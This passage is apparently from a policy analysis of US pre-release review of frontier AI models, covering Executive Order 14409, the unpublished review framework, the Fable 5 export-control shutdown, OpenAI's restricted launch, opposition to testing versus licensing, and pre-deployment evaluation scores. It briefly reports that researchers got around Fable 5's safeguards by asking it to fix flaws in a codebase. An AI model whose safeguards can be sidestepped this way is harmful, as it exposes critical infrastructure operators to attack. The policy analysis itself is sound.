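The abandoned draft would have made testing voluntary, although some press accounts describe it as a mandate. The draft, reproduced in full in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, provides for a "voluntary framework" under which developers "would be able to" give the government access for up to 90 days. It also has the same clause disclaiming mandatory licensing as the order that President Trump later signed. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* wrongly says that the draft included a "90-day mandatory pre-release review period" and gave the government formal authority to evaluate models.

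In the section on model review, the only substantial difference between the unsigned draft and the final order is the change from 90 days to 30. Neither version requires developers to report their training plans or test results, although The Next Web says that the final order softened such requirements. An earlier draft may have been stricter, but the one President Trump declined to sign was voluntary. Tech Policy Press reached the same conclusion and noted that the text did not support his description of it as a "blocker."

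Sacks welcomed the new version when President Trump signed it on June 2. In a post quoted in MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026), he wrote that companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases." The shorter period answered his objection about speed, but he relied on the disclaimer to address his fear of a future mandate, since a later administration could make a 30-day review compulsory as easily as a 90-day one.

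### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up the review. The Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to lead it. NIST had only a consulting role, even though its CAISI was already testing unreleased models.

Under Section 3(a), officials use a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Defense Department. The order gives the consulted officials no veto and developers no way to appeal.

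Officials may share the assessments with developers "as appropriate," so a company cannot count on seeing them. Alder, the imaginary company whose model Larch can break into hospital computers, could not look up the threshold and check Larch against it, so it would have to ask officials whether Larch exceeded it.

Section 3(b) lets it do so. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model
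- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access

The government must protect the model while it has access. The framework is to include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of an insider stealing or leaking the model.

The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, makes this point. If Alder gave the government access to Larch on September 1, its partners could start using the model on October 1. If they had it to themselves for another month, the public would wait until November 1, about 60 days rather than 30. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model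 before the public does.

That stage is also where the review could do the most good. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators of critical infrastructure that might get access to covered models. With a month's head start, a hospital could use Larch to find and repair security flaws in its own systems before a criminal had the same tool. A small hospital might not have anyone who could do this, but the order also created a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate the repairs.

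The order does not specify what happens after a bad result. The government does not have to write a report, and the company does not have to fix anything or wait any longer. On paper, the review is weaker than a testing mandate because a developer can refuse the test or ignore its findings.

### What section 3(c) rules out

Section 3(c), as published in the Federal Register, provides that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, this disclaimer was written to answer the charge of back-door licensing. In his June 2 post, Sacks went further, writing that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime.

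The clause is narrower than Sacks suggested. It prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority to require a licence, but not from using a different law. Section 5 preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency," which includes the Commerce Department's power over exports. Commerce used that power against Anthropic ten days later, which contradicted the spirit of the order but not its wording.

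The president also gave up very little by signing the clause. As Just Security points out, the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. Courts would probably have struck down an order that claimed such a power. The clause was useful to companies mainly as a public statement of policy that they could quote back to the administration.

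Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. If officials kept Larch for 40 days, or leaked it, Alder could not sue them for breaking the order, though it might have a claim under another law.

### The framework nobody published

Officials finished the detailed terms, known as the framework, by the August deadline. On August 4 the White House met with leading AI companies to discuss them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those present and that the companies agreed to the arrangement. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Microsoft also reviewed the framework.

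The public did not get to see the framework, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only companies in the process would receive the details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. It was also unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners, which matters to Britain because its own institute tests American models.

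There is good reason to keep part of the system secret. A developer that knew the NSA's threshold could train or present a model to score just below it, and a foreign intelligence service could learn what the agency can measure. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process and the threshold, while the framework covers matters such as confidentiality and access. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone," and did not claim that the framework was classified.

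*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing people briefed on the August meeting, that the framework covered only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework reportedly did not clearly define "state-of-the-art," and it excluded open models, although the order itself does not.

If that account is correct, the review would cover a closed model that could hack into a hospital but not an equally capable open one, even though developers cannot withdraw an open model once they release it. The exclusion spares open-source developers a delay, but those who had not seen the framework could learn of their exemption only through press reports.

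Smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter asking President Trump to publish the framework. Its signers included the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. They accepted that officials might withhold some portions for national security but wanted the standards, structure and operating details made public. They also argued that Congress needed the framework while writing its own rules.

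In mid-October, Conner still listed open questions about which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether a participating company could still share its model with foreign governments.

### Two releases that the government changed

Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argued in August that the administration's arrangement amounted to licensing (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). He conceded that no single step created a licensing regime, but argued that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The title of his October article again called the arrangement a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System." The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on June 26, had reached a similar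 conclusion, and its author had predicted this outcome when President Trump signed the order.

Both relied on what had happened to Anthropic and OpenAI that June. The export-control directive of June 12 barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

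The directive followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as narrow, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same weaknesses and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

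In the letter lifting the controls on June 30, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Fable 5 returned the next day, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organizations.

In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened the model to around 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer."

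Altman wrote publicly that the limited preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The public therefore waited at least 12 days longer than OpenAI had intended.

OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, and found that it did not reach the company's own "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own in those tests. OpenAI also acknowledged that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and called the model's abilities a "broader step change."

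That phrase matters because Sacks had written three weeks earlier that officials had agreed to apply the order only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities," and not to ordinary new versions. GPT-5.6's number made it look like an ordinary new version of GPT-5.5, but it may have qualified based on OpenAI's description. Without a public threshold, nobody outside the process could tell whether officials had kept to the limit Sacks described.

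### What happens to a company that declines

Under the order, a company that declines a review faces no fine or other penalty and can release its model on the day it planned. No company is publicly known to have refused to take part, but because the framework is secret, one could have done so without outsiders finding out.

Companies that stay out would still risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations, according to the law firm analysis on Mondaq. The federal government is also a large customer. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose." A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing ("Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case," The Next Web, October 2026). That dispute concerned the terms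 of a contract rather than testing, but it showed other developers how this administration might respond if they refuse its requests.

The Fable 5 shutdown is weaker evidence about what happens when a company refuses testing than it first appears. Anthropic had worked with the US government to test the model's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so officials were not punishing it for skipping a test. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." If that is accurate, the government acted because it thought Anthropic had responded badly to a problem found after release. Cooperating before a launch therefore does not guarantee that a company can keep selling its model afterward.

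OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, but it came only two weeks after the action against Anthropic, and nobody knows what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused. The company wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default" and said it was accepting a short-term step to reach wider availability sooner.

| Feature of a licensing system | Executive Order 14409 | Practice in June and July 2026 |
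|---|---|---|
| The developer must apply | No | No general rule; OpenAI showed the government its plans |
| A standard for release | None; a secret threshold decides only which models are covered | None published |
| Officials can stop or limit a release | No | Yes, by a binding order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI |
| Time limit for officials | 30 days before partners get access; none after that | None; 18 days for Anthropic and at least 12 for OpenAI |
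| Appeal | None | None used; the companies negotiated in private |

Conner's charge is well supported for those two companies that summer. Both needed the government's agreement before they could sell their best models freely, and Anthropic got its models back only after accepting conditions that extended to future ones. It is harder to call this a general licensing system, because officials changed two launches by different means before the framework was finished. The public record does not show whether the finished framework has delayed or altered any release.

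The arrangement of June 2026 was also worse for companies than a licensing law in some ways. A law would have let Alder read the standard, apply by a known date and challenge a refusal. Instead, Alder could launch Larch on a Tuesday and have to switch it off on Friday evening for reasons that officials had not put in writing.

### What the opponents got right

Opponents had warned that voluntary review would turn into approval. It did so after 24 days, under the president who had signed the disclaimer, not under a later administration as they had expected. The fear that officials would use delay as leverage also looks reasonable, since Anthropic had to negotiate terms for its models' return.

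Their remedy is less convincing. The Commerce Department would still have had the export powers it used against Anthropic if President Trump had never signed the order. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the directive was the first known American use of export controls of this kind, and its authority did not come from the order. OpenAI did connect its limited release with the order, saying it was helping the administration develop the framework and "a repeatable process for future model releases." But White House officials could have made the same request without the order.

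Several parties on different sides of the argument would prefer to limit the president's discretion by law. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but he wants mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overturn a restriction. He worries that a president could otherwise give a new model to one political party before an election and withhold it from the other, or hold back a company whose rival the president's family had invested in, though he presents both cases as hypothetical. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute.

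The Atlantic Council article has the most detailed plan. CAISI would carry out the safety reviews, and the Commerce Department could restrict a model only on a written CAISI finding. Officials would have to publish the criteria for a restriction, and Congress would receive the evidence for an emergency order within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The article also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can lead to enforcement, so the criteria should not depend on what companies volunteer.

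Under those rules, the 48-hour deadline would have made more difference to the Fable 5 shutdown than the expiry date. Congress would have had the government's evidence by June 14, while Anthropic was still disputing whether the weakness was serious enough to justify taking the model away from customers. The expiry date would not have shortened the shutdown, which ended after 19 days.

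## Why testing mandates drew less opposition than licensing

Voluntary testing has met little resistance in the United States, and several people who reject government approval of AI models accept some kind of test. David Sacks, for example, rejected "an FDA for AI" but welcomed a 30-day voluntary review of models' hacking ability. Nobody has shown that a legal duty to test would meet less resistance than a licence, though positions like his have encouraged the view that testing is easier to get through American politics. Congress has voted on neither for frontier models, and California's SB 1047, the state bill that came closest to a testing mandate, was vetoed.

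### Signs of opposition

Opposition to a policy can take the form of public statements, comment letters, lobbying, votes and vetoes. Of these, recent public statements best support the claim that testing mandates drew less opposition than licensing. In May 2025 Sam Altman told senators that a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be "disastrous," but he did not object to tests. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, as saying that models should come out only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug." But by May 18, 2026, Axios' *Scoop* reported, even administration officials who supported testing had backed away from the idea of government approval.

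Earlier statements suggest the opposite. In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft called for licensing in principle. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a testing bill that was close to becoming law, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead of the states.

Votes and vetoes give mixed evidence on whether testing mandates drew less opposition than licensing. Most California legislators were willing to require tests, and SB 1047 passed the Senate by 32 to 1 and the Assembly by 48 to 16, but the governor vetoed it. No bill to license frontier developers has reached a governor or president, so there is no licensing veto to compare with this one.

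Much of the industry's visible lobbying concerned state laws. In 2025, Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith complained to Congress about differing state rules (PYMNTS, *Coalition Asks US House to Reject Freeze on State AI Regulations*). In January 2026, a group of organizations asked Congress to temporarily override some state laws (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, 2026). Federal testing bills may have drawn little opposition partly because companies saw legislation in California and New York as a more immediate threat.

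The number of objections to a proposal also depends on how close it came to passing. Few companies will pay lobbyists to fight a bill they don't expect to pass. Altman's licensing agency had no bill text in May 2023, while SB 1047 needed only the governor's signature.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal are a fairer comparison because they tried both approaches. Their 2023 framework proposed licensing, and their 2025 bill, S. 2938, proposed compulsory testing. The framework never reached a vote, and Solender reported that the senators were still asking for a vote on the testing bill a year after introducing it. Switching from licensing to testing may have removed much of the opposition, but not enough to bring the bill to a vote in that time.

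### Six explanations

If testing mandates did draw less opposition than licensing, at least in part, one reason might be that a test alone gives nobody a veto. Under a testing mandate alone, Alder, the imaginary company that wants to sell its model Larch, runs the biological test and then decides for itself whether to release the model, so the worst result is an alarming report. A licensing requirement could leave Alder with nothing to sell. If this explanation is right, opposition should grow with officials' power to stop a release, even if the tests stay the same.

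Companies also test their models already, so a mandate might add little cost. Seven of them promised to do so in 2023, and critics of regulation have used that promise as an argument against a law. But running a test and waiting for officials to finish one are different expenses. If Alder expects Larch to bring in $1.2 billion in its first year, each day of delay postpones about $3.3 million in sales:

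| Wait before release | Sales postponed |
|---|---|
| 14 days | $46 million |
| 30 days | $99 million |
| 90 days | $296 million |

Alder would collect most of that money later, unless a rival took its customers in the meantime. If cost explains the pattern, companies should object much more to waiting than to testing.

A third possibility is that people associate licences with protection for large companies. Licensing lets only approved developers operate, while testing seems to treat everyone alike. If this explanation is right, start-ups, investors and free-market groups would oppose licensing but have few objections to testing.

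The choice of tester may matter too, since NIST is not a regulator and cannot punish anyone. Moving the same tests to an agency with enforcement powers would probably provoke more resistance.

National security concerns might also lead people who dislike regulation to support testing. A Republican who would oppose a general AI regulator may still want government scientists to check whether a model can help build a biological weapon. If so, tests for weapons and hacking capabilities should attract support from both parties and appeal especially to Republicans.

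The simplest explanation for the weaker opposition to testing is that most testing schemes were voluntary. A company that disliked the AI Safety Institute's terms could decline to sign, which costs less than hiring lobbyists. This would undercut the claim that testing mandates drew less opposition than licensing, because companies that accepted voluntary testing might still oppose a mandate.

### The same week in August 2024

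The best natural comparison comes from late August 2024, when the California Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28 and the AI Safety Institute announced its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic the next day. OpenAI had opposed the bill a week earlier but agreed to let federal testers examine major new models before release. Anthropic, which had pressed for changes to the bill, had told Governor Newsom that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

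The federal agreements probably drew less opposition than SB 1047 because they constrained companies less. They were voluntary, the tester had no powers, and a bad result did not prevent a release. SB 1047 was compulsory, forbade releases that posed an unreasonable risk, and let the state attorney general sue. The appeal of national security can't explain the different receptions, because both schemes dealt with hacking and weapons. The cost of testing can't either, because both companies already tested their models.

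Opposition to the bill also weakens the idea that only licences raise fears of entrenching incumbents. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few start-ups could afford. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator still opposed it as a threat to small companies and open-source developers. Some of these companies and developers build products on larger companies' open models, so a rule that discouraged Meta from publishing weights could hurt them without applying to them.

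Senator Wiener dropped a planned state agency from the bill before the Assembly voted, but the opposition continued. This is some evidence against the explanation that opposition depended on who would do the testing, although the attorney general kept the power to sue.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which had no ban on risky releases. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only after negotiating the removal of a similar ban. Both cases suggest that the power to block or punish a release caused a large part of the opposition. But SB 53 also dropped the legal duty to assess each model before release, so either change may have made Newsom more comfortable with the bill.

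### A reporting duty that blocked nothing

President Trump revoked the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, even though it let companies release whatever they liked and would have taken little of their time. This suggests that opposition to AI rules did not depend on whether they let the government veto a release.

The AI Safety Institute, which ran a voluntary scheme within NIST, remained, while the compulsory scheme run by the Bureau of Industry and Security, a regulator, did not. This supports both the explanation that the institute's scheme survived because it was voluntary and the explanation that it survived because it belonged to NIST, but it doesn't show which factor mattered.

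The revocation is also weak evidence of how people felt about test reports, because President Trump cancelled the whole order, along with many other Biden policies. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas." A reporting duty in a separate law, passed with Republican votes, might have lasted longer.

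### Ninety days of voluntary access

The draft order of May 2026 is the hardest case to explain if testing drew less opposition because it was voluntary. Companies could ignore the order, it concerned only dangerous hacking ability, and it gave nobody a formal veto. It still provoked enough objections that President Trump canceled the signing.

The Washington lobbying firm BGR (2026) reports that some industry officials had wanted the 90-day access period cut to 14 days. Its managing director Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the final 30-day period "a minor win for the tech industry." He thought the order was otherwise much the same as the earlier drafts and did not remove the fear of a future mandate.

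Waiting time explains part of the resistance. At Alder's rate of sales, cutting the period from 90 days to 30 would bring forward almost $200 million in revenue. Sacks welcomed the shorter version, which suggests he could accept a fast test. But a company worried only about waiting could have declined to take part. The objections make more sense if companies expected refusal to be difficult, or expected a later government to make participation mandatory.

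| Explanation | AI Safety Institute agreements against SB 1047 | Reporting duty | 90-day draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test gives nobody a veto | Supports: the disputed bill banned some releases | Weakens: the duty blocked nothing | Weakens, unless companies expected officials to block releases anyway |
| Companies already test | Weakens: OpenAI tested its models and still opposed the bill | Weakens: the burden was small | Mixed: the tests were familiar, but the wait was expensive |
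| Fear of incumbents attaches to licences | Weakens: investors in start-ups opposed a testing bill | Little evidence | Weakens: critics raised the same fear about the review that followed |
| NIST is not a regulator | Supports, though dropping a state agency did not end the fight | Supports: NIST's office outlasted the regulator's scheme | Supports slightly: Treasury was to lead part of the work, and industry questioned its expertise |
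| National security appeals to both parties | Weakens: both schemes covered weapons and hacking | Weakens: the duty rested on a defense law | Weakens: a narrow focus on hacking did not prevent objections |
| Most schemes were voluntary | Supports | Supports | Weakens, unless companies expected the scheme to become compulsory |

Whether a scheme was voluntary explains the level of opposition better than any other single factor, but the draft order shows that a policy's wording alone doesn't determine how companies react. They seem to judge how much control officials will have over a release in practice, including by delaying it. That would explain the calm response to the AI Safety Institute, the fight over SB 1047 and the alarm in May 2026. It explains the end of the reporting duty less well, and party politics probably played a larger part in that.

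### Who accepts tests and rejects approval

The companies and trade groups that accept testing but oppose approval requirements have mostly endorsed voluntary testing. The Business Software Alliance's support for CAISI, for example, is weak evidence of how its members would respond to daily fines for skipping a test.

| Organization or person | Position on testing | Position on approval or blocking |
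|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed testing agreements and asked for a stronger CAISI | Altman asked for licences in 2023 and rejected prior approval in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Signed a testing agreement with CAISI in 2026 | Asked for licences in 2023; Smith focused on other subjects in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Its draft bill provides for outside evaluators | Would let the government block a model by proving imminent catastrophe in court |
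| Business Software Alliance | Supports voluntary work with CAISI | No comparable statement in its support for CAISI |
| David Sacks | Accepted a voluntary 30-day review | Rejected an FDA for AI |
| Humans First | Wants mandatory testing | Wants government approval |

Anthropic comes closest to accepting compulsion, but its draft would put the burden of proof on officials, whereas a licence would put it on the company.

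Some of President Trump's supporters want government approval of AI models as well as testing. Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* quotes a letter from the group Humans First backing "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems. The letter's examples of existing controls included those on nuclear materials and aircraft certification. The group treated testing as a step toward approval rather than a compromise that avoided it.

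Opposition to a testing bill may have little to do with the tests. A coalition letter to Senate Majority Leader John Thune, published by Check My Ads, attacked a draft federal bill for overriding state laws. It called the bill's proposal to let CAISI write rules on audits "legitimate" and said Congress should consider it without preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies criticized the White House's review framework in September 2026 for its secrecy. Counting either letter as opposition to testing would overstate resistance to it.

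### What pollsters asked

Polls measure opposition among voters, most of whom never write to an agency, and lobbyists can defeat a bill that voters support. In July 2024, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, publicized an AI Policy Institute poll showing broad support for SB 1047. Newsom vetoed the bill two months later.

Among the public, the supposed advantage of testing over approval is small or missing.

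| Sponsor and date | Sample | Testing | Approval or blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | 1,228 respondents | Establish the AI Safety Institute in law: 56% in favor | Safety standards and approval by a government board: 73%, against 7% for no regulation |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 2026 | 750 Republican voters | Independent testing required by law: 71%, against 17% for voluntary company tests | Power to delay a model that experts consider a serious threat: 81% yes, 8% no |
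| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A bill requiring companies to test before release: 71% to 13% | A formal review before wide release, introduced by comparison with new drugs: 68%, against 20% for light-touch oversight |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Independent review before deployment: 89% | Federal power to block a system "found to pose a risk": 80% |

The January 2025 figures come from Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. The 2026 figures come from Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll*, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies for AI rules, and the AI Policy Institute publicizes Americans' support for them. Verasight, a polling company, sponsored its own survey.

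Only the Verasight poll shows clearly lower support for blocking than for testing, and four in five respondents still supported blocking. Its interviews took place on June 18 and 19, while the Commerce Department's export controls were keeping Anthropic's most advanced models off the market. In the Republican poll, support was ten points higher for blocking than for testing. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of giving the government more power, because the questions also differ in other ways. People are likely to say yes when asked whether officials should delay a model that experts already consider dangerous, but a licence would also delay harmless models while officials checked them.

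When the Republican poll asked how the government should handle risky systems, 50% chose a review "like how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates new medications," while 41% chose the statement that the government "must approve" systems before release. Both answers describe a form of approval, since the FDA also approves drugs before companies may sell them, so the nine-point gap does not show that voters prefer a test to a licence. They may simply like a familiar agency or dislike the word "must."

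Naming the president can also raise or lower support. In the same poll, 77% of Republican voters supported a plan for government testing after being told that President Trump was considering it. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, polled 1,000 Americans with YouGov on May 7, 2026, and found that 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters supported the White House's plan to vet models. The two groups gave equal support to safety evaluations in a separate question that didn't mention the White House.

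That survey recorded only 4% opposition to vetting, with 14% neutral. A month later, the AI Policy Institute found 19% opposition to a formal safety review after giving respondents arguments on both sides, including the danger of red tape and slower innovation. The samples and questions differed, but very low opposition is easier to find when a question doesn't mention drawbacks.

Support for testing also varied within the AI Policy Institute's poll, depending on the proposal. A voluntary arrangement letting government experts test models for national security risks had 59% support, while requiring companies to test before release had 71%. Democrats accounted for much of the difference. Their support rose from 56% to 72%, compared with 65% to 72% among Republicans. Democrats may have been wary of giving President Trump's officials early access to models, though the pollsters did not ask for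 their reasons.

Those results give the national security explanation only modest support. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that Republicans favored security testing by the government more than Democrats did, but that it was the least popular of the eight kinds of oversight compared. The Institute for Family Studies found almost identical support for evaluating national security risks (88%) and effects on children and families (87%). Security may matter more to officials deciding which policies they can defend than to voters.

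Republican support for the office also grew. In January 2025, 48% of Republicans wanted Congress to establish the AI Safety Institute in law. In June 2026, after the office had been renamed CAISI, 66% supported doing the same, while Democratic support rose only from 63% to 67%. The new name, the Republican president then overseeing the office, and the 2026 question's mention of cyberattacks and biological weapons could each have contributed to the increase.

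Public support for testing also depends on who does it. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a Gallup survey in which 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to test its own. Respondents could evidently choose more than one. People who support "testing" in a poll that doesn't name a tester may disagree about any actual bill.

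Pollsters rarely ask about fear of incumbents separately, so it is hard to find in these surveys. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters in February to choose between two long statements. One warned that heavy rules would "lock in incumbents," but also called for fast deployment, narrow liability and little regulation. Only 10% preferred it, while 80% chose the statement favoring human control and accountability. Neither statement suited voters who worried about monopolies and wanted strict rules. There is at least some suspicion of the industry in the Verasight survey, where 43% thought that its own regulatory proposals were designed mainly to benefit companies.

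### When a failed test blocks the release

A test that a model must pass before sale is a form of preclearance, even if it goes by another name in the bill. In July and August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 adults about such a test. Its questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covered programs that make important decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and medical treatment. A program that failed "would not be approved for general use."

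Respondents read five arguments on each side. The most persuasive argument against the plan, which 69% found convincing, was that federal officials would gain too much power and could insert their own bias. Still, 79% favored the plan at the end, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. Respondents had no "not sure" option, which may have raised the figure. The plan, which could keep a product off the market, was at least as popular as two weaker measures. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a companion summary from the Program for Public Consultation, reports 78% support for auditing programs already in use and 74% for making companies disclose training information to the government on request.

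This survey did not concern frontier models, and people may want stricter rules for software that can deny them a mortgage than for a chatbot. But polls on advanced AI have had similar results. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that about 73% of 2,000 adults wanted regulation "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment." In early 2023, before licensing became a prominent proposal, a Monmouth University poll found 55% support for an agency that would regulate AI much as the FDA regulates drug approval, according to AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety*.

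The difference matters much more in Washington, and a testing bill can lose its advantage over licensing even if it gives no one a veto. S. 2938 has no pass mark, but Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that it would prohibit deployment until a model met required safety criteria, and Reason described the process as "testing and approval." That reading is understandable because the bill bans selling models outside the program. Its sponsors therefore risk the opposition a licensing bill would draw, without gaining the power to stop a dangerous model.

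A testing mandate can differ from licensing in practice even if it lets officials block a release. Suppose the agency is short of staff and takes six months to review Larch. Under a licence, Alder has to wait. Under a law that requires a test by an outside evaluator and lets officials intervene afterward, Alder can start selling once the evaluator finishes. The public, rather than the company, then bears the consequences of official delay, so industry has good reason to prefer the second system.

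The SAFE AI Act, which combines government testing with a power to block models, appeared at the start of December 2026, so companies have had little time to take positions on it. Their response will be more informative than their praise for voluntary testing, especially if they also comment on Senator Schiff's licensing bill, the MONITOR Act.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Federal lobbying reports provide limited evidence of which bills companies opposed. Lobbyists must name the bills they worked on and report their total income or spending each quarter, but they don't have to say which side they took or how much they spent on each bill. The reports can show that a company lobbied on both the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, but not that it opposed only one.

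Letters and proposed amendments would reveal more, particularly if a bill changed one feature at a time. Each of these changes to the SAFE AI Act would test a different explanation:

- If the sponsors removed the power to block models but kept compulsory tests, and companies then dropped their opposition, the veto was the main problem.
- If companies kept fighting the weaker version, compulsion itself was a problem.
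- If a 14-day limit on government tests won them over while the blocking power remained, delay mattered more than the veto.
- If moving the tests from NIST to an enforcement agency produced new objections, the choice of tester mattered.
- If an exemption for small developers satisfied investors in start-ups, their fear of incumbents was genuine and did not depend on the word "licence."

California's legislative records already allow a partial test, because committee analyses list the organizations that register for or against a bill. A researcher could check which opponents of SB 1047 stayed neutral on SB 53 and read their letters for the reasons. The public comments on the Commerce Department's 2024 reporting rule would add a case in which the government had no power to block a release. If companies accepted the request for test results but objected to quarterly deadlines or the risk of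 leaks, that would suggest they were concerned about cost and confidentiality.

To measure public opinion, a pollster could randomly assign respondents to consider one of two laws. One would require an independent test before release, and the other would require the same test plus government permission. Both groups would read the same description of the tester, dangers and expected delay. A second experiment could keep the permission requirement and vary the delay between 14 and 90 days.

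## What tests before release have found and missed

Voluntary commitments, testing mandates and licences all depend on tests that detect danger early enough for someone to act. There is little public evidence that tests can do this. CAISI has completed dozens of evaluations, but under its current and former names it has published detailed results for only two models that it tested before release, both from late 2024. Most of its later reports cover Chinese models that were already public.

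### Two American models in late 2024

The American and British AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) jointly tested two models before release: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on October 22, 2024, and OpenAI's o1, which came out on December 5. They summarized the results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The testers asked each model questions with known answers, gave it tasks to carry out with software tools, and had scientists watch it work. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and they compared o1 with all four of those models.

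| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" level tasks from a set of 47 hacking challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving another AI model, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
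| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

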